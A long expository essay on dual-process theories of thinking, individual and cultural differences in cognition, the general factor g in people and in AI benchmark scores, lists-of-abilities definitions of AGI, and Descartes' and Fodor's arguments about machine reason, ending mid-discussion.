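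A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but for most people 10 cents comes to mind at once. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Algebra gives the correct price. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that more than half of the students who tried this problem at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong.

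Kahneman explains the mistake with the theory that people have two kinds of thinking. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, describes type 1 thinking as fast, automatic and able to handle a lot at once, and type 2 as slow, controlled and limited in capacity. In some versions of the theory the two run side by side, while in others type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which type 2 thinking may or may not correct. The default version fits the bat and ball problem well, because the wrong answer seems to come to mind automatically and the right one seems to need effort. According to *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, people have distinguished two kinds of thought like these since antiquity, and the idea is now very popular in psychology, economics and philosophy.

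Evans (2008) listed the features that different theorists had given to each kind of thinking and found their descriptions remarkably consistent. But theorists can agree on a list even if its features don't occur together in people's thinking. The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised this objection in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They considered whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient, and argued that nobody had shown that these features occur together in two sets.

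The bat-and-ball problem is one of their examples. As the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts, they point out that people can't stop 10 cents from coming to mind, which is typical of type 1 thinking. But that answer comes to mind only for people who intend to solve the problem, and intention is supposed to be typical of type 2.

The essay adds that no experiment has made people come up with a different first answer. This seems too strong, because some people think of the right answer straight away. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer reasoning problems, including versions of this one, against a tight deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, then answer again with no time limit. Many who were right the second time had already been right the first time. So slow thinking doesn't always produce the correct answer, which is a further difficulty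 for a theory that links fast thinking to wrong answers and slow thinking to right ones.

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich defend a more modest version. They define type 2 thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the small store of information people hold in mind while using it, and treat speed and most other features as typical but not essential. Evans, Stanovich and several other theorists replied to Melnikoff and Bargh's objection in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), saying that people in the field had already rejected the view that all the features occur together.

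The modest version is easier to defend, but it gives us less reason to believe in exactly two kinds of thinking. Tasks can use more or less working memory, so the difference could be one of degree. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who thinks a single process underlies both quick and careful judgement, remarked in *Only One?* (2013) that the theory Evans and Stanovich ended up with looks much like his own.

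Both sides of this dispute accept that the same person sometimes goes with the first answer that comes to mind and sometimes works the problem out, so we can ask what follows for AI without settling the dispute.

### Differences between people

People report very different experiences of thinking. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies these experiences by giving people a beeper that goes off at random during the day. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer later asks them about each moment in detail. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used this method with 30 American students, collecting ten moments from each. About a quarter of the moments included inner speech and about a third included mental pictures. Just over a fifth included what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words or images. These proportions varied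 widely between students.

The review article *Inner Speech* concludes that adults differ widely in how they use and experience inner speech. *Inner speech and the body error theory* quotes Hurlburt and colleagues' finding that people usually experience it as speaking in their own voice without making a sound. But *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, about people whose language was impaired by brain damage, describes a man who sometimes saw the words in his head as if on a teleprompter.

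Reports like these could be wrong, since people may misremember an experience or describe it the way the interviewer seems to want. If the differences are real, some should affect what people can do. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. But the two groups did equally well at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought people do partly by talking to themselves.

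Mental imagery shows the same pattern. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and two colleagues described 21 people who had never been able to call up mental pictures at will, and named the condition aphantasia. A later survey of about a thousand people suggested that just under 1% have no visual imagery and about 4% have little or none. Zeman's participants could still say how many windows their homes had, and described relying on "knowledge", "memory" or some model that they didn't experience as a picture. In a 2021 study by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people with aphantasia who drew rooms from memory included fewer objects than other people did, but placed them just as accurately and were less likely to add things that hadn't been there.

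It is less clear that whole cultures think differently. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues argued that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to context and relationships, while Westerners tend to think analytically, picking out objects and applying rules. Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett (2001) showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes and asked them to describe what they had seen. The Japanese students mentioned the background about 60% more often.

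Ara Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues (2002) studied reasoning more directly. They showed people an object and two groups of similar objects. Every member of one group shared a single feature with the object, while the members of the other resembled it overall. When asked which group the object was more similar to, European Americans tended to go by the single feature and East Asians by overall resemblance. When asked which group it belonged to, both mostly went by the single feature, so the difference, if real, is in which method people use by default rather than which methods they have.

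Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Gregory Murphy, David Bosch and ShinWoo Kim (2017) gave Norenzayan's task to Americans in five experiments and found that they consistently preferred overall resemblance, the supposedly East Asian choice. Other researchers had reported that Americans and Chinese people move their eyes differently when looking at pictures, but a later team that included the eye-movement expert Keith Rayner found no such difference. Differences between individuals are therefore better established than the contrast between East and West.

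### Whether there is a human process to copy

If people often reach the same answer in different ways, it might seem that AI has no human process to match, and so asking it to match one makes no sense.

Asking a machine to copy human thinking still makes sense when people think in different ways, but it then means copying *a* human process rather than *the* human process. If people count the windows in their homes in three different ways, a machine could still use one of the three. The variety does make this demand harder to justify as a condition on human-level intelligence. Nobody thinks that a person with aphantasia is less intelligent for counting windows without a mental picture, so the bare fact that a machine counts them in some other way can't show that it is less intelligent either.

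A critic could reply that human ways of thinking, though varied, share features that a machine's may lack, such as a small working memory. Perhaps a machine should at least fall within the range of human variation, but the critic then has to explain why that matters. If the reason is that machines outside the range will make mistakes that people don't, or will need far more practice, we can test their performance and learning directly.

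How someone reaches an answer is still useful evidence of how well they will do on other problems. Someone who has memorised that the ball costs 5 cents gives the same answer as someone who has solved the equation, but if the total changes from $1.10 to $1.30, only the person who solved the equation is likely to get 15 cents. Similarly, a machine that reaches familiar answers in an unfamiliar way may go wrong where we wouldn't expect it to, and learning about its method can warn us.

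These differences in thinking don't matter if AI only has to match human performance. The answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 5 cents, whoever works it out and however they do it. We still have to choose which people to compare the machine with, but we don't have to know how they think. Whether a machine with a very different architecture could carry out the same functions as a mind is a separate question.

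In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing allowed that machines might think differently from people. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then considered the objection that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserved to be called thinking but was "very different from what a man does". Turing thought this a strong objection, but replied that it needn't worry us if a machine could play the game well anyway. On this view, success in the game is evidence of intelligence, but a machine might fail only because it thinks in an unfamiliar way.

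*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) applies a similar idea to large language models. It answers the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models don't think because thinkers must be rational and language models aren't. The paper replies that only something that thinks can be irrational. A rock isn't irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. They may not apply to some kinds of thinking either, such as association, in which one idea simply brings up another. The paper concludes that if language models think, they think only by association. This is harder to accept for reasoning models, which at least appear to check and correct their steps. But the more general point, that a machine could think without thinking in the way we value most in ourselves, doesn't depend on that conclusion.

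### Comparing models with people

Since people differ, it matters which people a language model resembles. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the models' (a correlation of −0.70). The models also seemed analytic in Nisbett's sense. Given shampoo, hair and beard, an analytic thinker pairs hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, while a holistic thinker pairs hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair.

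Later researchers found that the resemblance depends on how people use the models. When Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) asked later GPT models to answer as someone from a particular country would, the answers moved closer to local people's answers in 71–81% of countries and territories. Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT model and ERNIE, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu, and found that both were more holistic in Chinese than in English. So a language model, like a person, doesn't have one fixed style of thinking.

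Other researchers have compared how hard people and models work on the same problems. The number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that a reasoning model writes before answering is a rough measure of its effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research found that models wrote most on the problems that took people longest, as MIT News reported in November 2025. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of the model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correlated with people's response times at 0.57 on average within a task, and at 0.97 across the averages for seven tasks. The second figure rests on only seven points, so it is less impressive than it looks.

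Critics objected that two systems can find the same problems hard for different reasons. A cyclist and a car both take longer to travel ten miles than one, but they don't work in the same way. Critics also noted that models sometimes write long passages about "2 + 2", which suggests that the models have learned to be wordy. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that effort varies with the problem in similar ways for people and models, not that both go through the same steps.

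Hu and Wang tested the suspicion about wordiness on two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In simple arithmetic, both models nearly always wrote more when a sum had more numbers, longer numbers or digits to carry. People are reliably slower when they have to carry in sums written in digits, but not in sums written in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. Wordiness alone would not easily explain this. The match with people also stayed the same when Hu and Wang changed the models' setting for reasoning effort, but this is much weaker evidence, because in arithmetic the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote.

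Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. Each of 120 participants read the beginning and end of 40 short stories, drawn from a set of 160, and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. After adjusting for text length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between people's times and the reasoning models' output. Even at 0.55, the model's output accounts for only about 30% of the variation in people's times. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, and Arthur couldn't show that DeepSeek-R1, at 0.33, was reliably closer to people.

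Models and people also tended to get the same stories wrong. People chose the official answer 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this to suggest that the models were reasoning about the stories and hadn't memorised the answers. But with only two options, 47.8% is slightly worse than guessing, so some of the official answers may be doubtful.

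The match also seems to depend on the task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compares people and models on 50 problems about made-up words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but the overall results didn't support a general link between the models' effort and people's.

All these comparisons use people's average time on each problem. In Arthur's experiment, about 30 people read each story, and some may have pictured the scene while others talked it through or went with their first impression. A model could match the average closely without working the way any of them did.

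Centaur, the language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on human choices, can also be used to predict how long people take to choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they used Hick's law, which holds that people take longer when their choice is less predictable. They measured how evenly Centaur spread its predictions across the options and used this to predict nearly four million response times. Their predictions accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for the language model Centaur was built from and 77% for psychologists' own models. Centaur can therefore help predict when people will take longer to choose, even though it doesn't itself spend longer on hard choices.

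A model can even do better than people because it works differently. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisits an experiment in which people had understood puzzling statements better than every model tested, including GPT-4. Given the same task, with each statement and its question shown together, the newer reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 both did better than people. A person has to read the words in order and remember them, whereas a model has access to the whole text at once.

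## General mental ability in people and in AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however they work out their answers. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in many populations, with tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and much else. When a large group takes a varied set of tests, nearly every pair of tests correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained all the correlations.

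*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes two current meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of test scores. Psychological g would be a real feature of the mind that makes those scores correlate, such as Spearman's "mental energy" or the efficiency of a particular brain network. Psychometric g is well established and helps predict how people do at school and at work, but anyone who argues from g that the mind is one thing has to rely on psychological g.

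### What the general factor measures

Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Psychologists rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores are spread), which makes the total variance 4. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of this total as possible. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always seem to capture more. Since every pair of tests has the same correlation, the best weights are equal, at ½ each.

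Without the weights, the sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, made up of the four variances of 1 and twelve covariances of 0.5 (there are six pairs of tests, and each counts twice). Halving every score divides the variance by four, which leaves 2.5. There is a quicker way to get the same number:

1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5%

The first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance, and a person's score on it serves as an estimate of their g. The other three components account for 12.5% each. If the tests didn't correlate, the first component would account for only 25%, the same share as a single test.

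The percentage also depends on the number of tests. For *k* tests that all correlate with one another at *r*, the percentage is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*, so ten tests correlating at 0.5 give 55%. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

Because g summarises differences between people, an ability that everyone had to the same degree would add nothing to it, however important that ability was. If everyone scored the same on every test, there would be no g, but their minds would be no less unified than ours.

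### Broad abilities

Some tests correlate more closely than others. A person's vocabulary predicts their general knowledge better than it predicts how well they can rotate shapes in their head. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, groups abilities that correlate closely. It has three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom.

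According to *M3GIA* (2024), the theory now has 16 broad abilities, of which nine have wide support:

- fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems)
- comprehension and knowledge
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- short-term memory
- long-term storage and retrieval
- processing speed
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing

The other seven, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also lists, include smell, touch, control of movement and specialised knowledge.

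These abilities aren't modules in Fodor's sense. Psychologists identified them by finding which test scores correlate across people, which doesn't show whether separate mechanisms produce them. Some critics of g, such as Howard Gardner with his theory of multiple intelligences, think g hides the abilities that matter most. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes both g and more specific abilities, so a person can have a high g and still be much better with words than with shapes.

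### Why test scores might correlate

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations don't require a general ability. Suppose a mind is made up of 1,000 small processes, each of which varies from person to person independently of the others. Each test uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 500 processes work.

Any two tests share about 250 processes, because each process in one test has an even chance of being in the other. If each process has a variance of 1, the variance of each test is 500. The covariance of two tests comes only from the processes they share, so it is 250, and the correlation is 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. The first component of four such tests accounts for 62.5% of their variance, as in the example above.

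Yet this mind has no general ability. With ten tests, a process has only about one chance in a thousand of contributing to all of them, so we would expect just one of the 1,000 processes to do so. The first component would still account for 55% of the variance, because each pair of tests shares some processes.

Different sets of tests give almost the same g, but this doesn't establish that a single ability exists, because Thomson's imaginary mind would give a similar result. Krakauer cites research in which the g from different sets correlated at more than 0.95. In Thomson's mind, total scores on two separate sets of 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95, because each set would draw on nearly every process many times.

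The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. On this view, abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child who reads well learns more mathematics from textbooks, and learning mathematics may in turn make it easier to follow a complicated text. Suppose each of two abilities ends up at its own potential plus a quarter of the level that the other reaches:

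*x* = *a* + *y*/4 and *y* = *b* + *x*/4

The solution is *x* = (16*a* + 4*b*) ÷ 15 and *y* = (4*a* + 16*b*) ÷ 15. If the potentials *a* and *b* are uncorrelated and equally variable, *x* and *y* still correlate at 0.47. Mutualism seems to predict that improving one ability should improve others, but there is evidence that training mostly improves the skill trained. Its defenders can reply that abilities help each other only a little at any moment, and that this help adds up over childhood.

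Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, resembles Thomson's account but drops the assumption that tests draw on processes at random. Most tests require control processes for keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, along with more specialised processes for words, numbers or shapes. Tests overlap most in the control processes, which plausibly depend on the brain's multiple-demand network. This would explain why unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, which demand a lot of control, tend to be among the best measures of g.

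Spearman's explanation could still be right. But we would expect a strong general factor under any of the four explanations, so finding one can't show that the mind has a single faculty of intelligence. For the same reason, finding a general factor in machines can't show that they have such a faculty.

### Looking for g in AI models

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis on language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, expected to find a positive manifold because people have one. In the version they published in 2024, which covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks, they found a positive manifold and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance.

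The groups beneath that factor didn't match the human ones. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), specialised knowledge merged with reading and writing into one ability, although the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory separates them in people. This is unsurprising for systems that learned nearly everything from text.

Krakauer, who also co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, studied how the general factor changes over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in late 2025. Companies don't test every model on every benchmark, so his table is only 42% full. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 pairs of them correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on five major benchmarks, and for these the first component accounted for 90% of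 the variance, much more than in people.

He then divided the models by release date and compared their scores on four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
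| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers in the second period all did much the same thing, training ever larger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Later they specialised. Some built reasoning models, some trained heavily on code, and some gave their models tools such as search engines.

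The fall to 64% is the most striking result in the table but the least reliable, because it is based on only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer says his statistical test can't be applied to so small a group. A sounder comparison uses seven models from each of the two middle periods and five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In that comparison, the first component fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer calls this "real architectural divergence", but with only seven models in each group, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the fall.

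Saturation may also have contributed. Once models get nearly everything right, the small differences between their scores are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. Krakauer treats a benchmark as nearly useless for telling models apart once scores pass 90%, and leading models reached that level on several of his benchmarks during the years he covers.

Even if we take the 64% at face value, the latest models would have gone from an unusually strong general factor to one about as strong as ours, rather than becoming a set of narrow specialists. Four tests give a higher percentage than many tests would. With 20 tests and the average correlation of 0.43, the earlier formula gives a first component of about 46%, well inside the human range.

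### What is left after removing g

Krakauer also subtracts the general component from the five benchmarks and finds that seven of the ten correlations between them turn negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that, apart from their general ability, models gain skill in one area at the expense of another.

Arithmetic explains most of this. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average pairwise correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like.

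Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs look a little like two broad abilities, hard reasoning and carrying out familiar procedures, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

Krakauer concludes that AI is heading towards something more varied rather than towards AGI. He assumes that progress towards AGI should show up as a single component that explains more and more of the differences between models. But this component, the general factor, measures only how strongly models that do better on one task tend to do better on others. A set of models ranging from very poor to mediocre at everything would have a very strong general factor, while a set of models that were all equally excellent at everything would have none. The factor can therefore weaken while every model becomes more capable in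 every way.

### Shared ability or shared investment

The positive manifold seems to hold on newer tests. According to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance across ten recent benchmarks covering science, programming, following instructions and using tools. The benchmarks' loadings, which are roughly their correlations with the factor, run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

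The research organisation Epoch AI has found a weaker factor in a larger set of benchmark scores with more gaps. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Epoch used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and filled in missing scores from those of similar models.

A second, much smaller component puzzled the analyst. Models scored higher on it if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the highest-scoring models were indeed all Claudes. The component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's well-known focus on coding and computer use.

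Epoch offers two explanations of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict similar human test scores. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

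Time and size also produce correlations. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, scores on different benchmarks can correlate because models get better at most things with each generation. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the average correlation between his five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but far from all of it.

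Adjusting for the date doesn't remove the effect of scale, because companies release small and large models in the same month. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that across 29 models, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for about 25% of the variation in the general factor. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, which would make them good and bad at similar things even if they had no general ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that the factors depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks researchers include. Adding a hundred small, old models to the sample would almost certainly make the general factor look stronger.

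People's test scores have some of these problems, since schooling affects nearly all of them. But psychologists can draw a representative sample of people, while AI companies choose what to train their models on, often knowing which benchmarks others will use to judge them. The best evidence for a deep ability would come from training a model on one subject and finding that it improved at others. Epoch suggests a more modest test of whether a new and unusual benchmark correlates with the general component, but notes that this is hard to do without knowing what the models saw in training.

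### Putting models and people on one scale

Based on these correlations, Epoch AI has combined 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score, then finds the capability that best fits all the model's results. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and says that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field.

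The S-shaped curves are almost flat near the top, so when a benchmark is saturated, models with very different capabilities get nearly the same score. In the simplified model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 95% on one benchmark leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points in an AI model's place on the index, compared with about 0.75 points for a lower score.

A single scale of ability works less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people can solve nearly all the visual puzzles in a benchmark called ARC-AGI but can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. People therefore rank above these models on one test and below them on the other, which a single ranking can't show.

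*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model and each group of people four scores. As of late August 2026, the leading models scored above every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than the average person but still behind experts. The lab thinks the science result owes more to breadth of recall than to the ability to do science. The human scores support this, since even people with doctorates in chemistry got only 43% on the chemistry part of a test of hazardous knowledge.

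Only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the lab had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. In four of its ten runs, the best models came out below the average person on puzzles. The lab itself set the number of skills at four, because its runs gave conflicting results when it allowed only three.

### Tests of AGI based on lists of human abilities

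A tester can list the abilities that people have and check a machine for each, instead of looking for a general factor. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth ten points, and leaves out touch and movement to test the mind rather than sensors or limbs.

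| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero scores for memory storage come from tasks such as recalling what the user said yesterday or the ending of a film they watched together last weekend. People remember such things without trying, but a model with fixed weights has to rely on notes that its software saves.

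Developers make up for a model's missing memory by giving it enormous amounts of text to read at once, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Whether they count as cheating depends on what we want the machine to match. If only its performance matters, looking up yesterday's conversation in its notes is good enough as a way of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the memory workaround is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience, which is a claim about performance that testers can check.

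They admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to form lasting memories. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but a simple sum lets strong parts compensate for weak ones. If that comparison is right, the lowest score would be more informative than the total, and GPT-5's lowest score was zero. The total is also out of date, because the project's page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 when last checked in August 2026.

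A more basic problem with the list is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ, so it can miss abilities that almost everyone shares. An intelligence test for adults wouldn't include a question about whether a cup still exists after someone covers it, because every adult would pass, even though a machine might fail. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding tests of common sense and of the ability to judge whether events in a video are physically possible.

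A low score can also have more than one cause. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) points out that a system may fail because it lacks the ability or because it never encountered the material, just as a competent adult may know nothing about a subject they haven't studied. A high score may mean only that the answers were in the training data, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions and checking whether the score drops.

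Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with people more carefully. It also lists ten faculties, but draws them from cognitive science more broadly. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The framework tests how well a system performs and learns, but not how it produces its results.

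Testers would give the system private tasks for each faculty, so that it couldn't have seen the answers. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. DeepMind hasn't published such a profile for a real system. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create more.

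Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring below the human median on one or more of ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people also show such weaknesses by that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. If scores instead follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the proportion is one in eleven. A machine that beat the median on every faculty would then meet a standard that about 90% of the people it was compared with do not.

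An ordinary person doesn't have to meet this standard. Someone who is very bad at mental rotation can still run a company, partly because other people make up for what they can't do. The standard may still be reasonable for AI, since a weakness in a machine that millions of people use may matter more than the same weakness in one person.

### How uneven one model is

The results also depend on a model's harness, the software that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from earlier steps. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use. They accept that better software can then make the same model count as more intelligent, which seems odd, since we wouldn't normally say that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Krakauer thinks that testing a modern model without its tools is like testing a literate person without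 letting them write anything down.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how large the effect can be. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of 43 research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. ARC-AGI-3 is a quite different test, made up of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, it scored 99.9% on the same day.

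With the standard harness, Astra has the uneven profile that researchers call jagged. It is nearly perfect at mathematics that almost nobody can do but falls well short on games that people can solve. With the other harness, the same model's two scores are almost equal. The shortfall may therefore have had less to do with working out the rules than with keeping track of what had already happened. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, and 62.7% is the fairer figure for that purpose. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to what a machine can do with the best software available.

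Astra's two nearly perfect scores, however, don't show that its abilities are even, because neither benchmark tests whether a model will remember next week what it worked out today. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of memory.

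## The argument that human reason is a universal faculty machines lack

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes allowed that a machine might do many things as well as any person or better, much as a clock measures time more accurately than we can. But he predicted that it would fail at other things, and that its failures would show that it acted only from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Conversation was one of his tests. He could imagine a machine that cried out when touched in a particular place, but not one that could put words together in enough different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

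Descartes thought that no machine could match people in every situation, because reason can deal with anything, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action and can't have enough of them.

Descartes' argument works only if reason is a single instrument. If people instead reason with thousands of specialised mechanisms, as Cosmides and Tooby think, he has no reason to think that a machine couldn't have enough of them too. The evidence from brain injuries and brain scans fits his view better than their theory does, since people seem to tackle unfamiliar problems with general-purpose systems. But those systems are parts of the brain, whereas Descartes thought that reason wasn't physical. If brain tissue can be arranged into a general instrument, other materials might be too.

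Descartes's premise that a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action was the first to fail. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine. Modern computers work on this principle, so the same chip can play chess and calculate someone's tax. In the 1980s, a defender of Descartes could reasonably reply that each task still needed its own program, and that nobody could write enough of them. That reply is much less convincing for large language models, which will attempt nearly any task described to them, though nobody wrote a program for it.

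So the defender needs something else that reason can do and a computer can't. Fodor supplied the best candidate, people's ability to use anything they know when they decide what to believe.

### Fodor's argument about belief

Fodor's *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) contrasts thinking with reflexes. Even if you are certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, you will blink when he jabs a finger towards it. What you know about him doesn't affect the reflex. But a chess move depends on what the player believes about the position, the rules and her opponent, and on whether she wants to win.

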